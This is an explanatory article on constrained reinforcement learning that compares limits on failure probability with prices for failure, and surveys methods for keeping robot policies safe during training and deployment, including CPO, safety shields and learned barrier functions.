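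Researchers call this last-iterate convergence, because the guarantee applies to the final policy. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) introduced early methods of this kind, and *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proved convergence for any number of constraints when the learner can evaluate policies exactly. Many earlier proofs required every state to be a possible starting state, which is rarely realistic. Lu and colleagues drop this requirement. The number of policy updates their simplest fast method needs grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, where ε is the permitted error in both the return and the constraints, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates.

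### Should a coin flip decide the risk?

The best randomized policy has at least as high a return as the best deterministic one, but Geibel and Wysotzki chose deterministic policies because they are efficient and make the agent's behavior predictable. The loss in return may be small. They cite a result by Feinberg and Shwartz for problems where return and risk have the same discount factor. With one constraint and a fixed starting state, some optimal policy randomizes in at most one state, and only between two actions. In a problem with many possible policies, the best deterministic one may be very close to the edge of the convex hull. In the example with three routes, avoiding randomness lowers the return by 0.28, which is less than 4 percent.

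An agent can sometimes use memory instead of randomness. In the monitoring task, an agent that repeats the sequence R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂ spends exactly a third of its time in each location without making any random choices. An operator of prospecting robots could likewise schedule four short routes and five long ones in every nine outings.

But choosing the short route by schedule or coin flip doesn't make it any safer. Once the coin selects the short route, everyone involved knows that this outing has a 10 percent risk, and the long route is still available. No difference in terrain justifies taking more risk on this outing than on the last. By contrast, a robot that divides its risk budget between firm and loose ground takes the larger risk where taking risk increases return the most.

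The owner of a large fleet who cares only about how many robots are lost has little reason to object, since 5 percent will fall either way. If the outings carried passengers, flipping a coin would even be fairer than publishing a schedule. Each passenger would face the same 5 percent risk before the flip, whereas a schedule would assign some of them a 10 percent risk in advance.

Schmid and colleagues warn that optimal policies under a limit on failure probability may be "controversial", because they can deliberately violate safety to lower the average cost. In a simulated fishery, the policy had to keep the stock above a critical level for 100 steps with a probability of at least 75 percent. When a collapse was likely, the optimal policy tried to catch whatever fish remained. This raised the average catch to 130 units, compared with 122 for a method that penalized every step below the critical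 level. Schmid and colleagues consider the formulation suitable for tasks that restart from the same state many times and where further violations do no additional harm. A fishery does not meet the first condition, because it does not restart after a collapse.

The entropy bonus doesn't resolve this objection. In the monitoring task, the agent chooses at random so often that every long episode comes close to the required fractions. At the ravine, the robot chooses a route only once per outing, so a single randomized policy still sends it along the short route on 43 percent of outings.

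Methods such as the one in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) aim for a final policy that doesn't choose routes by coin flip. A user who wants every outing to respect the limit must apply it to each route separately. The best choice is then the middle route, which isn't optimal under any fixed penalty for failure.

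## Should people state a price for failure or a limit on it?

The choice between a price and a limit also depends on values. Geibel and Wysotzki describe a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's yield, and they consider it inappropriate to include in it the cost of an explosion that affects human lives, so they let the user limit the probability of an explosion instead. Critics of limits reply that setting a limit also trades lives against yield, but without stating the rate of exchange.

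### Why people write limits

Chance-constrained programming, the branch of optimization that limits the probability of violating a constraint, began when Standard Oil of New Jersey had to plan heating oil production for demand that depended on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall that the first model treated nature as an opponent in a game, which wrongly gave the weather a "clairvoyant malevolence". The company's policy was to meet all demand, but it had failed to do so several times. A limit on the probability of a shortage could express a policy of almost always meeting demand.

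Wets (1996), in *Challenges in stochastic programming*, gives other reasons for setting a limit on failure. A contract may specify how reliable a system must be, or managers may know how much unreliability the public will accept. With a limit, the modeler also doesn't have to calculate what each failure would cost. A utility function, which scores every outcome by how much the decision maker wants it, could in theory replace the limit, but Wets notes that such functions are often very hard to assess and that many decision makers don't think of themselves as maximizing one.

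Regulators have a further reason to set a limit, because the owner of a building does not bear all the losses from its collapse and may therefore accept more risk than society would. *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints* (Pozzi, Malings and Minca, 2020) gives the example of a building code that keeps a structure closed to the public when its probability of failure is too high, whatever the owner wants.

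A limit is also easier to interpret. Geibel and Wysotzki object that a large negative reward for failure leaves the resulting risk unknown. Paternain and colleagues think limits are often much simpler to specify than weights.

The explosion argument does not justify a limit of 5 percent, however. An operator who raises the limit from 4 to 5 percent accepts a higher chance of deaths in exchange for more yield. Someone who refuses every such exchange needs a limit of zero. Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, make this point about engineers who consider any chance of failure infinitely worse than none. Such engineers should choose only among designs that can't fail, and in typical problems those designs are unaffordable or don't exist.

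The argument does support keeping yield and risk separate until someone with the authority to weigh them has seen both. People who live beside the plant can understand and object to a 5 percent chance of an explosion more easily than a penalty of 200 in a reward function, because the penalty's effect depends on every other number in the function.

### The case for a price

The theoretical case for a price rests on the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A person whose preferences satisfy these axioms acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. If every failure is equally bad and, apart from failure, only the average return matters, that person maximizes the average return minus a fixed price times the probability of failure.

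A limit conflicts with the independence axiom, which implies that adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options should not reverse a preference between them. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the robot can take only the short or the long route past the ravine. The short route exceeds the limit, so the robot takes the long one. Now suppose a coin flip will decide whether the outing goes ahead. Before the flip, a plan to take the short route has a return of 5 and a risk of 0.05, while a plan to take the long route has a return of 3 and a risk of 0.005. The short route is now within the limit and has the higher return, so the robot chooses it, although the chance of cancellation has no bearing on which route is better.

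Bordley and Pollock give a simpler objection. Suppose one design meets all its safety constraints with exactly the required probability, and another always meets them but costs a penny more. An optimizer that minimizes cost under the limit will choose the first, and the engineer may never learn about the second. Under modern product liability law, a company can be liable for an injury that a negligibly more expensive design would have prevented. Similarly, the robot would choose a route with a return of 7.50 and a risk of 0.05 over a perfectly safe one with a return of 7.49. Any price for failure above 0.2 would reverse that choice.

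The limit also does not depend on how much money is at stake. Suppose a design earns two units of profit without a certain safety measure and one unit with it. If the limit allows the design without the measure, the optimizer omits the measure whether a unit is a few dollars or a hundred billion. Bordley and Pollock argue that a court might excuse the omission if a unit is a hundred billion dollars, but not if it is a few dollars.

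Since engineers find utility functions difficult to specify, Bordley and Pollock ask them for something more familiar, which is how likely a given level of performance is to be good enough. They treat the required performance as an uncertain target and choose the design that is most likely to reach the target and satisfy every safety constraint. If the target has an exponential distribution with mean k, and the return v is certain, the score is

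probability of no failure × (1 − exp(−v/k))

If the returns of the three routes are treated as fixed amounts, the short route scores highest with k = 10 and the long route scores highest with k = 2. With k = 3, the robot takes the middle route, which scores 0.872, compared with 0.868 for the short route and 0.856 for the long one. No fixed penalty would select the middle route. It scores highest here because extra samples are worth less once the robot has probably collected enough.

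But someone still has to choose k. Bordley and Pollock suggest choosing a value that makes the solutions resemble past successful designs. They report that engineers commonly choose limits from past successes too, so on this point their method has no firmer basis than the one they criticize.

### One limit, different prices

Every binding limit implies a shadow price, the return gained per unit of extra permitted risk. For one narrow class of problems, Wets shows how to convert a limit on the probability of a shortage into a price for each missing unit. Suppose a company pays $2 to keep one more barrel of heating oil in stock, and the barrel is needed only when there would otherwise be a shortage. If the company stops adding barrels when the chance of a shortage is 5 percent, it is acting as if each missing barrel cost $2/0.05 = $40. A limit of 1 percent implies a price of $200.

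The same limit can imply very different prices for failure in two places. Suppose a company sends one robot to a plain and another to a ridge, and each must keep its risk of failure within 0.05. The limit implies a higher price on the ridge, because the best samples there are close to the edge and extra risk would add more to the return than on the plain, where the robot can already reach most of the samples safely.

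| Allocation | Plain: risk | Plain: return | Ridge: risk | Ridge: return | Total return | Expected falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same limit at both sites | 0.05 | 8.0 | 0.05 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 0.10 |
| Risk moved to the ridge | 0.03 | 7.8 | 0.07 | 14.0 | 21.8 | 0.10 |

The shadow price is about 10 on the plain and 100 on the ridge. Moving 0.02 of permitted risk from the plain to the ridge therefore lowers return on the plain by 0.2 and raises it on the ridge by 2, with the same expected number of falls. The company could instead keep the original total return of 20 and lose fewer robots. If return on the ridge rises steadily with risk, a risk of 0.03 on the plain and 0.052 on the ridge would achieve this with 18 percent fewer falls.

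This is a strong argument for a common price when the failures are interchangeable, as they are for two identical robots with one owner. It is weaker when different people bear the risks. If the sites were chemical plants, people living near the second plant would face a 7 percent risk instead of 5 percent so that the company could earn more. A uniform limit would give both groups the same protection but lower the company's return.

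### When a forecast lowers the return

A limit can also make free information appear harmful. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for each crossing in any weather, but crossing on a stormy day damages it, and 5 percent of days are stormy. Without a forecast, the robot faces a 5 percent chance of damage each time it crosses. This meets a limit of 5 percent, so the robot crosses every day and receives an average daily reward of 10.

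With a perfect forecast, the chance of damage on any given day is either 0 or 100 percent. If the limit applies each day, the robot has to stay home in every storm. Its average return falls to 9.5, so the forecast has a value of −0.5.

*Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) described a problem of this kind in which partial and perfect information both had negative value, and perfect information was worth less. The robot's crossing can produce the same ranking. Suppose a weaker forecast identifies only one storm in five and never gives a false alarm. The robot then stays home on 1 percent of days. On the other days, the chance of a storm is about 4 percent, so it crosses. Its average return over all days is 9.9, which gives the weaker forecast a value of −0.1.

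If damage has a price, free information never has negative value. At a price of 50, crossing every day is worth 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7.5 and crossing only in good weather is worth 9.5, so the perfect forecast is worth 2. At a price of 5, the robot would cross in storms even with the forecast, so the forecast is worth nothing.

The dispute over Blau's example continued into the 1980s. Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, objected that Blau had only sketched the example's supposed connections to wider disagreements in statistics. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compared limits with models that penalize the consequences of each outcome. They called chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and found little evidence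 that people applied it with the necessary care. Charnes and Cooper (1983), in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, replied that the critics had incorrectly analyzed their own artificial example. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, called that issue tangential to their conclusions.

Ravi Jagannathan tried to remove the anomaly in 1985 by adding a utility function to the problem. LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, objected that this changes the problem, so sensible results for the new problem do not refute examples such as Blau's. Jagannathan (1987), in *Response*, offered a counterexample to LaValle's reasoning. LaValle's general point applies to the crossing, where a price removes the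 anomaly by replacing the limit.

Defenders of limits have two good answers in the case of the crossing. One is that the forecast lowers the robot's rate of damage from 5 percent to zero, while reducing its average return by 0.5. The value of −0.5 counts only the lost return. Anyone who would give up more than 10 units of return to prevent one damaged robot is better off with the forecast. This answer is correct, but it assumes that damage within the limit still matters and uses a price to measure how much.

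The other answer is that the limit need not apply each day. Charnes and colleagues had already distinguished limits on the total probability of a violation from limits on its probability given what the decision maker has observed in 1972. A total limit of 5 percent allows the robot to ignore the forecast and cross every day as before, so the forecast can't lower its best return. But the robot would then cross even when the forecast shows that a storm will damage it. Pozzi and colleagues note that the law typically punishes recklessness (knowingly exposing others to a risk) more heavily than negligence (failing to take due care). A total limit may therefore be acceptable for a company's own robots but not for a ferry full of passengers.

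### Owners who would rather not know

Applying a limit to each decision gives people a reason to avoid information. Pozzi and colleagues analyze the owner of a deteriorating structure who must repair it whenever its probability of failure exceeds a legal threshold.

Suppose the law requires a repair whenever the estimated probability of failure exceeds 5 percent. A repair costs 100 and removes the danger, while a failure would cost the owner 500. The current estimate is 4 percent, so doing nothing has an expected cost of 20. A free inspection would change the estimate to either 7 percent or 1 percent, with equal probability. At 7 percent the owner would have to pay 100 for a repair, although the expected loss without it is only 35. At 1 percent the owner would do nothing, at an expected cost of 5. The inspection therefore raises the owner's expected cost from 20 to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 5 = 52.5,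 so the owner would pay up to 32.5 to avoid it.

An owner just above the threshold has the opposite incentive. At 5.1 percent, the owner has to pay 100 for a repair. A nearly useless test that is equally likely to move the estimate to 4.9 or 5.3 percent would cut the expected cost to about 62, because half the time the owner would no longer have to make the repair.

Pozzi and colleagues propose penalties as a remedy. If a failure costs society 2,000, a penalty of 1,500 on top of the owner's loss of 500 makes the owner's costs match society's. Without an inspection, doing nothing then costs the owner 80 on average, which is less than a repair. With an inspection, the owner repairs if the failure probability turns out to be 7 percent and does nothing if it is 1 percent, for an average cost of 60. The inspection is now worth 20 to the owner, and the legal threshold is unnecessary. However, the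 regulator must know both the owner's and society's costs, and the owner must be able to pay the penalty after a collapse.

A robot that controls its own sensors would have the same incentive. If the limit applies to its current estimate of risk and its reward depends only on return, it can get more reward by not checking for hazards that could raise the estimate.

Shadow prices can help users decide what to measure. *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination* (2026), which studies how to coordinate self-interested agents, ranks sources of uncertainty by combining the shadow price of each constraint with the size of the uncertainty and the probability of the recommendation it affects. Even when a constraint has a high shadow price, collecting more data may not help much if uncertainty contributes little to its safety margin. The ranking reflects the benefit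 of a smaller safety margin, but not the possibility that the new information will be unfavorable.

### Choosing a limit and adding it up

Engineers often take their limits from earlier projects, so a figure such as 5 percent may reflect habit more than judgment. Bordley and Pollock acknowledge that an engineer could instead solve the problem for several limits, see how much each one reduces the return, and choose among them. This takes more computation, but it shows the implied price before anyone commits to a limit. In the three-route example, the middle route earns 1.5 more than the long one and adds 0.04 to the risk, which implies a price of 37.5 per fall.

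Official limits specify the period or activity they cover. For each commercial space launch, the US Federal Aviation Administration (section 450.101 of its regulations) limits the expected number of casualties among the general public to 0.0001 and any one person's chance of becoming a casualty to one in a million. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive sets the upper limit of tolerable risk of death per year at one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk.

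A per-launch limit allows more total risk as launches become more frequent. If every launch is exactly at the limit, ten launches a year produce an expected 0.001 casualties, or one every 1,000 years on average. With 200 launches a year, the average is one every 50 years, although each launch still complies. An annual limit does not loosen as activity increases, but the risk it allows still accumulates over the years. A worker who faces a one-in-1,000 risk of death every year for 40 years has about a 4 percent chance of dying from it.

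The prospecting robot's limit of 0.05 per outing is much less strict over a whole program. At that risk, if outings are independent, the chance of at least one fall passes 50 percent on the fourteenth. Over 100 outings, the company should expect five falls and has less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding them all. To keep the risk of any fall in 100 outings below 5 percent, it would need a limit of about 0.0005 per outing, and even the long route is almost 20 times riskier than that. The company could also nearly double the permitted risk without changing the rule, by counting each outing as two and applying the 5 percent limit to each half.

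The Health and Safety Executive combines a limit with something close to a price. Risks above the limit are normally unacceptable whatever the benefit. Below it, the operator must still reduce risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This requirement answers Bordley and Pollock's objection about the penny. A designer can give a robot the same kind of rule by having it maximize return minus a price for failure, subject to a limit on risk. With a limit of 0.05 and a price of 50, the middle route scores 5 and the long route scores 5.5, so the robot takes the long route instead of the middle one it would take under the limit alone.

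## Does the limit hold while the policy is still learning?

Training may produce thousands of policies that exceed a 5 percent limit before it produces one that meets it. Suppose the prospecting robot starts with a penalty of 20 for failure, which favors the short route past the ravine, where the risk of a fall is 0.10 per outing. If the multiplier takes 10,000 outings to rise far enough to change the robot's choice, the robot falls about 1,000 times first. Convergence theorems for Lagrangian methods do not rule this out, because they apply only to where training ends. An oscillating multiplier can also make the policy unsafe again after it has met the limit.

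In a simulator, those falls use only computing time, and the learner can use them to estimate the risk of failure. Unsafe training matters when falls damage a real robot, when a deployed robot keeps learning, or when an operator may stop training at any point and use the latest policy.

Even if every policy during training meets the limit, the total number of failures can be too high for learning on hardware. Mestres and colleagues used about 590 million steps to train a simulated humanoid to squat. At 50 steps a second in ten-second episodes, a physical robot would need 137 days of continuous training to complete those steps, or about 1.2 million episodes. If every policy along the way had a risk of exactly 0.05, the robot would fail in about 59,000 episodes. Learning on hardware therefore also requires far fewer episodes or a much stricter limit.

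Researchers measure safety during training in different ways. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a constrained learning algorithm, reports the fraction of training epochs whose average cost exceeded the limit, the time each algorithm took to recover, and the reward it kept while recovering. The fraction excludes the first 30 percent of training, when an untrained policy is likely to fail most often. Because it uses each epoch's average cost, an epoch can also count as safe even if some of its episodes far exceeded the limit.

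### Constraining each update

One way to keep training near the limit is to check each new policy before adopting it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced the algorithm of that name (CPO), which later papers still use as a baseline. CPO predicts a new policy's return and cost from data collected with the current one. If the new policy is twice as likely as the current one to take some action, each recorded use of that action counts double.

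As *TRC* (2023) sets it out, each update solves a small problem of its own:

maximize the predicted gain in return

subject to

current expected cost + predicted change in cost ≤ limit

average divergence of the new policy from the old one ≤ radius

The divergence measures how much the action probabilities have changed, and the radius defines a "trust region" in which the predictions should be reliable.

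Suppose the robot takes the short route with probability 0.30 and the long route otherwise, so its risk is 0.037. With a trust-region radius of 0.01, the first update can raise the probability of the short route to about 0.365, and the second can raise it to about 0.433, where the risk is 0.049. The trust region would allow a third update to reach about 0.50, but the cost constraint stops it at 4/9, where the risk reaches 0.05.

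The prediction is exact in this example because the robot makes a single choice from a fixed starting point. In a longer task, a new policy takes the robot to places it rarely visited under the old one, and the old data may contain little about the ledges there. A smaller radius limits how large the resulting prediction error can be. Tangri and Calliess therefore describe CPO as bounding the worst possible violation at each update, which is a weaker guarantee than keeping every policy within the limit.

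The 2017 CPO paper begins with an update that guarantees both better performance and satisfied constraints. This update penalizes divergence from the old policy, but when the discount factor is close to 1, the penalties are so large that training would advance in tiny steps. CPO replaces the penalties with a trust region to allow larger steps. It also solves the optimization problem for each update only approximately, treating return and cost as linear near the current policy.

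### The robust safe gradient flow

Mestres and colleagues extend a more recent method, the robust safe gradient flow. Let g be the gradient of the return and k the gradient of the risk. At each update, the algorithm chooses the direction v that is closest to g among those that satisfy

α(ρ(π) − δ) + k·v + (β/2)|v|² ≤ 0

and moves the parameters by ηv, where η is the step size. The first term is the current excess risk, multiplied by a constant α. The second is the rate at which risk would change in direction v. The third restrains long moves, because the gradient describes the risk accurately only near the current policy.

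If the policy's risk is below the limit, the excess is negative and the risk may rise a little. At the limit, the algorithm can't choose a direction that raises the risk, and above the limit it has to choose one that lowers it. A formula gives v directly, so this adds little computation. The rule uses only the present excess, whereas a Lagrange multiplier accumulates past violations.

In the same robot example, the policy's only parameter is the probability of taking the short route. Raising that probability increases the return at a rate of 4 and the risk at a rate of 0.09. Let α = 1, β = 0.1 and η = 0.5.

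| Probability of short route | Risk | Direction v | New probability | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.037 | 0.134 | 0.367 | 0.043 |
| 0.444 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.444 | 0.050 |
| 0.600 | 0.064 | −0.172 | 0.514 | 0.056 |

If the algorithm uses the exact risk and gradients and takes short enough steps, a policy that starts within the limit stays within it. If the policy starts above the limit, each update multiplies the excess by at most 1 − αη, which is one half here.

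In practice, the learner has to estimate these quantities from episodes. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is safe, then with probability at least 1 − Kp, every policy over K updates satisfies

ρ(π) − δ ≤ b + ε + (√d b′ + ε)² / (2α(β − Lη))

Here b is the bias in the estimate of risk, b′ is the largest bias in any component of its gradient, and d is the number of policy parameters. L limits how quickly the gradient can change, ε is the permitted sampling error, and p is the probability that, apart from bias, the estimates at one update are off by more than ε.

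The number of episodes must be large enough for both estimates. For the risk alone, each update needs at least

2 ln(4/p) / ε²

episodes. With ε = 0.01 and p = 0.001, that is about 166,000 episodes for a single update. The guarantee then holds over 100 updates with a probability of at least 90 percent, but over 1,000 updates the stated probability falls to zero. The requirement for the gradient grows with the number of parameters. The network that learned to squat has 163,840 weights between its hidden layers alone. If each component of the gradient estimate is at most 1 in size, the formula calls for about 67 billion episodes per update.

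More episodes reduce sampling error but not bias, and popular algorithms introduce some bias to reduce noise. PPO clips its updates, and critics replace observed outcomes with learned predictions. If a critic's risk estimates are 0.02 too low on average, the policy can settle at a true risk of 0.07 under a limit of 0.05. Mestres and colleagues note that a user can tighten the limit by the whole error bound. This helps only if the bound is smaller than the limit δ, and they don't have tight estimates of the biases in their own implementation.

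### A humanoid and a drone

In their experiments, Mestres and colleagues used the smoothed union-bound cost instead of the all-or-nothing constraint. Their program computes an ordinary PPO update, keeps it if it satisfies the inequality, and otherwise substitutes the closest one that does. They ran each task with five random seeds and measured the fraction of episodes with at least one violation.

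| Task | Safety requirement | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | Base at least 0.67 m high, roll within 20°, pitch within 29°, center of pressure inside the area its feet support | 0.10 |
| Humanoid squatting | Base at least 0.4 m high | 0.10 |
| Humanoid crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high | 0.10 |
| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the edge of the arena | 0.05 |

In walking, the method produced far fewer violations than PPO with the same task reward, and it eventually earned a comparable reward. In squatting and crawling, the robot learned to imitate recorded human motions while staying within the height limits, which PPO did not do. PPO had no safety term in these comparisons, so they show that the constraint works but not that it works better than other ways of limiting risk.

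On the squatting task, which provides that harder comparison, the new method was safer than CPO and performed the task better. It was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian, with very similar task performance. But PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe states was about as safe and performed about as well when given the right penalty weight. Mestres and colleagues object that the right weight depends heavily on the task and that it is unclear how to choose it beforehand. They tested several weights only on squatting, which is less direct evidence that the right weight depends on the task than a comparison across all four tasks would be.

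The drone had to avoid obstacles while flying to a target that moved every five seconds. Some obstacles wandered at random, and others flew toward the drone. This time PPO received penalties for entering the safety margin, for being on course to enter it within half a second, and for crashing. PPO traded safety for a higher return, and raising the penalties made its training unstable. The new method kept the violation rate low throughout training and achieved a comparable return.

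Mestres and colleagues report that their method needed little tuning on the drone and has no penalty to set. But it has other constants, and one of them, α, was 5,000 times as large for the drone as for the humanoid.

The paper also acknowledges that its experiments don't meet the conditions of the theorems. The step sizes were too large and the episodes too few. Each update of the squatting policy used 98,304 simulated steps, equivalent to fewer than 200 complete episodes. The learned critics and repeated optimizer steps introduced biases of unknown size. The height limit for crawling also tightened during training, a case the analysis doesn't directly cover.

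For the humanoid, α is 0.00002. With ε = 0.01, this makes the last term of the bound at least 2.5 even if the gradient estimates are unbiased, so the bound is useless for a probability, which cannot exceed 1. If a policy starts out unsafe, then over the roughly 6,000 updates the theorem guarantees a reduction of only about 6 percent in the excess. The simulated robots became safe much faster than that. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the algorithm works in practice, but the theorem explains little of its success.

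All training took place in simulation, so the low violation rate did not protect any physical robot. Mestres and colleagues then ran the finished policies on a real humanoid and a real drone without further training, but they report no failure rate for either machine. The drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside the arena.

### Checking each action

A shield, or safety filter, lets the learner propose any action and intervenes before the robot acts. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues, in *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, define the filtered action as the safe action closest to the one proposed. The engineer can design the filter separately from the policy, and it can protect the robot from its first action onward. But the filter needs a model of each action's effects. Lederer and colleagues assume a known probability distribution over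 the possible dynamics.

The filter has to keep the robot in non-failure states from which a safe action is still available. Checking only that the next state is not a failure isn't enough, because a robot already sliding toward the ravine may have no action left that would save it. Even if each step keeps the robot in these states with a probability of 0.999, the guaranteed probability of staying in them for all 500 steps is about 61 percent.

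The probabilistic shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues enforces a chosen risk budget, but it must be given the transition probabilities that matter for safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) instead learns the dynamics during training with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty, which is larger where there is little data.

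The shield also needs a simple backup controller and an "invariant set" of states in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. When the policy proposes an action, the shield predicts what would happen if the system took that action and the backup controller then ran for a fixed number of steps. For each step, it calculates a region that should contain the true state with very high probability. If none of these regions contains a failure state and the last one lies inside the invariant set, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup controller acts immediately.

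Suppose the robot's proposed action is to drive toward the rim, and the model predicts that the backup controller would stop it 0.8 meters short, with a standard deviation of 0.15 meters. At a tolerance of one in 100,000, the shield must allow for an error of about 4.3 standard deviations, or 0.64 meters, so it permits the action. With a standard deviation of 0.2 meters, the allowance would be 0.85 meters and the shield would block it. As the robot collects data and the model's uncertainty falls, the shield can permit more actions.

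By the union bound, a tolerance of 0.0001 per step guarantees at least a 90 percent probability of safety over 1,000 steps. Calculating the regions by formula also avoids the need to simulate about 46,000 futures for every action to certify this tolerance with 99 percent confidence.

Goodall compared the shield with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on ten tasks, with five runs each. For four of the tasks, the table gives the average return and the measured probability of safety at the end of training.

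| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart at a target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Reaching a target past an awkwardly placed obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

The shield reduces return the most on the cart-pole task. There the theorem guarantees a safety probability of 98 percent, and CPO achieved the same in tests. A user who limits the failure probability to 2 percent would therefore prefer CPO's final policy, which earned about five times as much as the shield. The shield used almost none of the permitted risk. On the hill and obstacle tasks, however, the shield was safer than CPO and earned more.

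On the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every one of the 1,000 steps, so the backup controller ran the robot throughout instead of the learned policy. The return of 1,000 came from staying upright, which the backup controller could already do. Goodall attributes the constant intervention to the small size of the region within which the backup controller could provably keep the robot, and considers finding larger regions for such robots an open problem.

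The shield did not prevent every failure during training either. Its guarantee assumes that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, and violations occurred early on, before the model had enough data. The perfect safety scores in the table come from the end of training. The comparison with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian is also uneven because they had no backup controller.

A learner without data or a model has no basis for calling its first action safe, so some prior knowledge is hard to avoid. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that its set of policies judged safe never becomes empty during learning if its statistical estimates hold and the user supplies suitable policies in advance. The gradient-flow guarantee likewise covers all of training only if the first policy is safe.

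### Learning a barrier along with the policy

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do without a backup controller and learn a barrier function, which assigns low values to starting states and high values to unsafe ones. If its expected value rises only slowly as the system moves, the system is unlikely to reach an unsafe state soon:

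probability of failure within T steps ≤ (starting value + T × largest expected rise per step) / lowest unsafe value

For example, with a starting value of 0.02, a rise of at most 0.0001 per step and a lowest unsafe value of 1, the risk over 300 steps is at most 0.05.

The algorithm learns the barrier from recorded states and estimates the barrier's expected rise with kernel methods, which base each prediction on similar past observations. When the barrier indicates a violation, the algorithm fits a simple linear model to the latest movements. It then finds the action that is closest to the proposed one while keeping the predicted barrier value below the unsafe level.

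Violations still occurred during training, ranging from 24 for an inverted pendulum to 105,113 for a four-legged "ant". On the pendulum, 90 percent of them occurred in the first 7 percent of training, but on the hill-climbing car, 90 percent occurred in the first 82 percent. Majumdar and colleagues don't report training violations for the Lagrangian methods they compared, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the barrier reduced them.

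The finished policies did well on the more complex robots. The ant earned 5,820 with no safety cost in tests, while the best Lagrangian method earned 1,404 with an average cost of 50. The hill-climbing car was an exception. It had a cost of 18.2, compared with 12.0 for a Lagrangian method that earned about the same. Training the ant took more than twice as long as it did with the other methods.

The algorithm also gives a lower bound on the probability of safety, which ranged from 57 percent for the car to 97 percent for the inverted pendulum. Most of these bounds are too low to guarantee a 5 percent limit on the probability of failure. They may also be overstated, because the published formula takes the smallest expected rise over all states, whereas the theorem requires a value that holds in every state.

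In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) put a learned barrier inside a planner. Several neural networks learn the dynamics, and a sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. The planner simulates many sequences of actions, discards those in which safety, as measured by the barrier, falls too fast, and takes the first action of the best remaining sequence.

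Their theorem tightens an earlier bound by accounting for how rarely the barrier value drops sharply. Suppose this value ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero or above in safe states. It starts at 0.9, its expected value never falls, and random disturbances change it with a standard deviation of at most 0.02 per step. Over 100 steps, the earlier bound, which uses only the barrier's range, limits the risk to 27 percent. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, the new bound can lower this to about 0.2 percent. Both bounds require the barrier condition to hold in the real system, but the planner can check it only in the learned model.

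### Updating a policy after deployment

A robot that has learned to do one task safely may no longer do it safely after learning another. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) prevents this by restricting the policy's parameters. The user supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. The algorithm lists every state that has at least one unsafe action and calculates a range for each parameter around its current value. As long as the parameters stay within these ranges, the policy's most probable action is safe in every listed state.

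To certify this, the algorithm checks the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has three safe actions and one unsafe one, a total above 75 percent is enough, because the unsafe action then has less than 25 percent and at least one safe action has more. If a parameter leaves its range during later training, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the range.

Anisimov and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds with ten seeds. In one, an agent that had learned to cross a frozen lake had to adapt to a new arrangement of holes. After ordinary retraining, it avoided the original holes in only 10 percent of episodes and never reached the original goal. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for the old task, raised the share of safe episodes to 60 percent, and the certified ranges raised it to 100 percent. All three methods learned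 the new lake perfectly. On the largest lake, an eight-by-eight grid, staying within the certified ranges slightly reduced performance on the new task. In a second world, where the agent collected apples and avoided poisoned ones, every method kept its paths safe on the original task.

The guarantee covers only the old task, so an agent can still fall into the new holes while it learns where they are. It also applies only when the agent takes its most probable action, but PPO explores by drawing actions at random. The method needs a finite list of states, each with at least one action that has no chance of leading directly to failure. Every action on the loose ground beside the ravine carries some risk, so the rule would label them all unsafe, and the robot would have no certified policy to start from.

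## How can a small probability of failure be checked?

Every way of limiting risk relies on an estimate of it, whether the method searches over penalties, adjusts a multiplier or divides a risk budget. If the estimate is too low, the policy can exceed the limit without warning. The obvious check is to freeze the finished policy, run it many times and count the failures, but the number of runs needed grows quickly as the limit shrinks.

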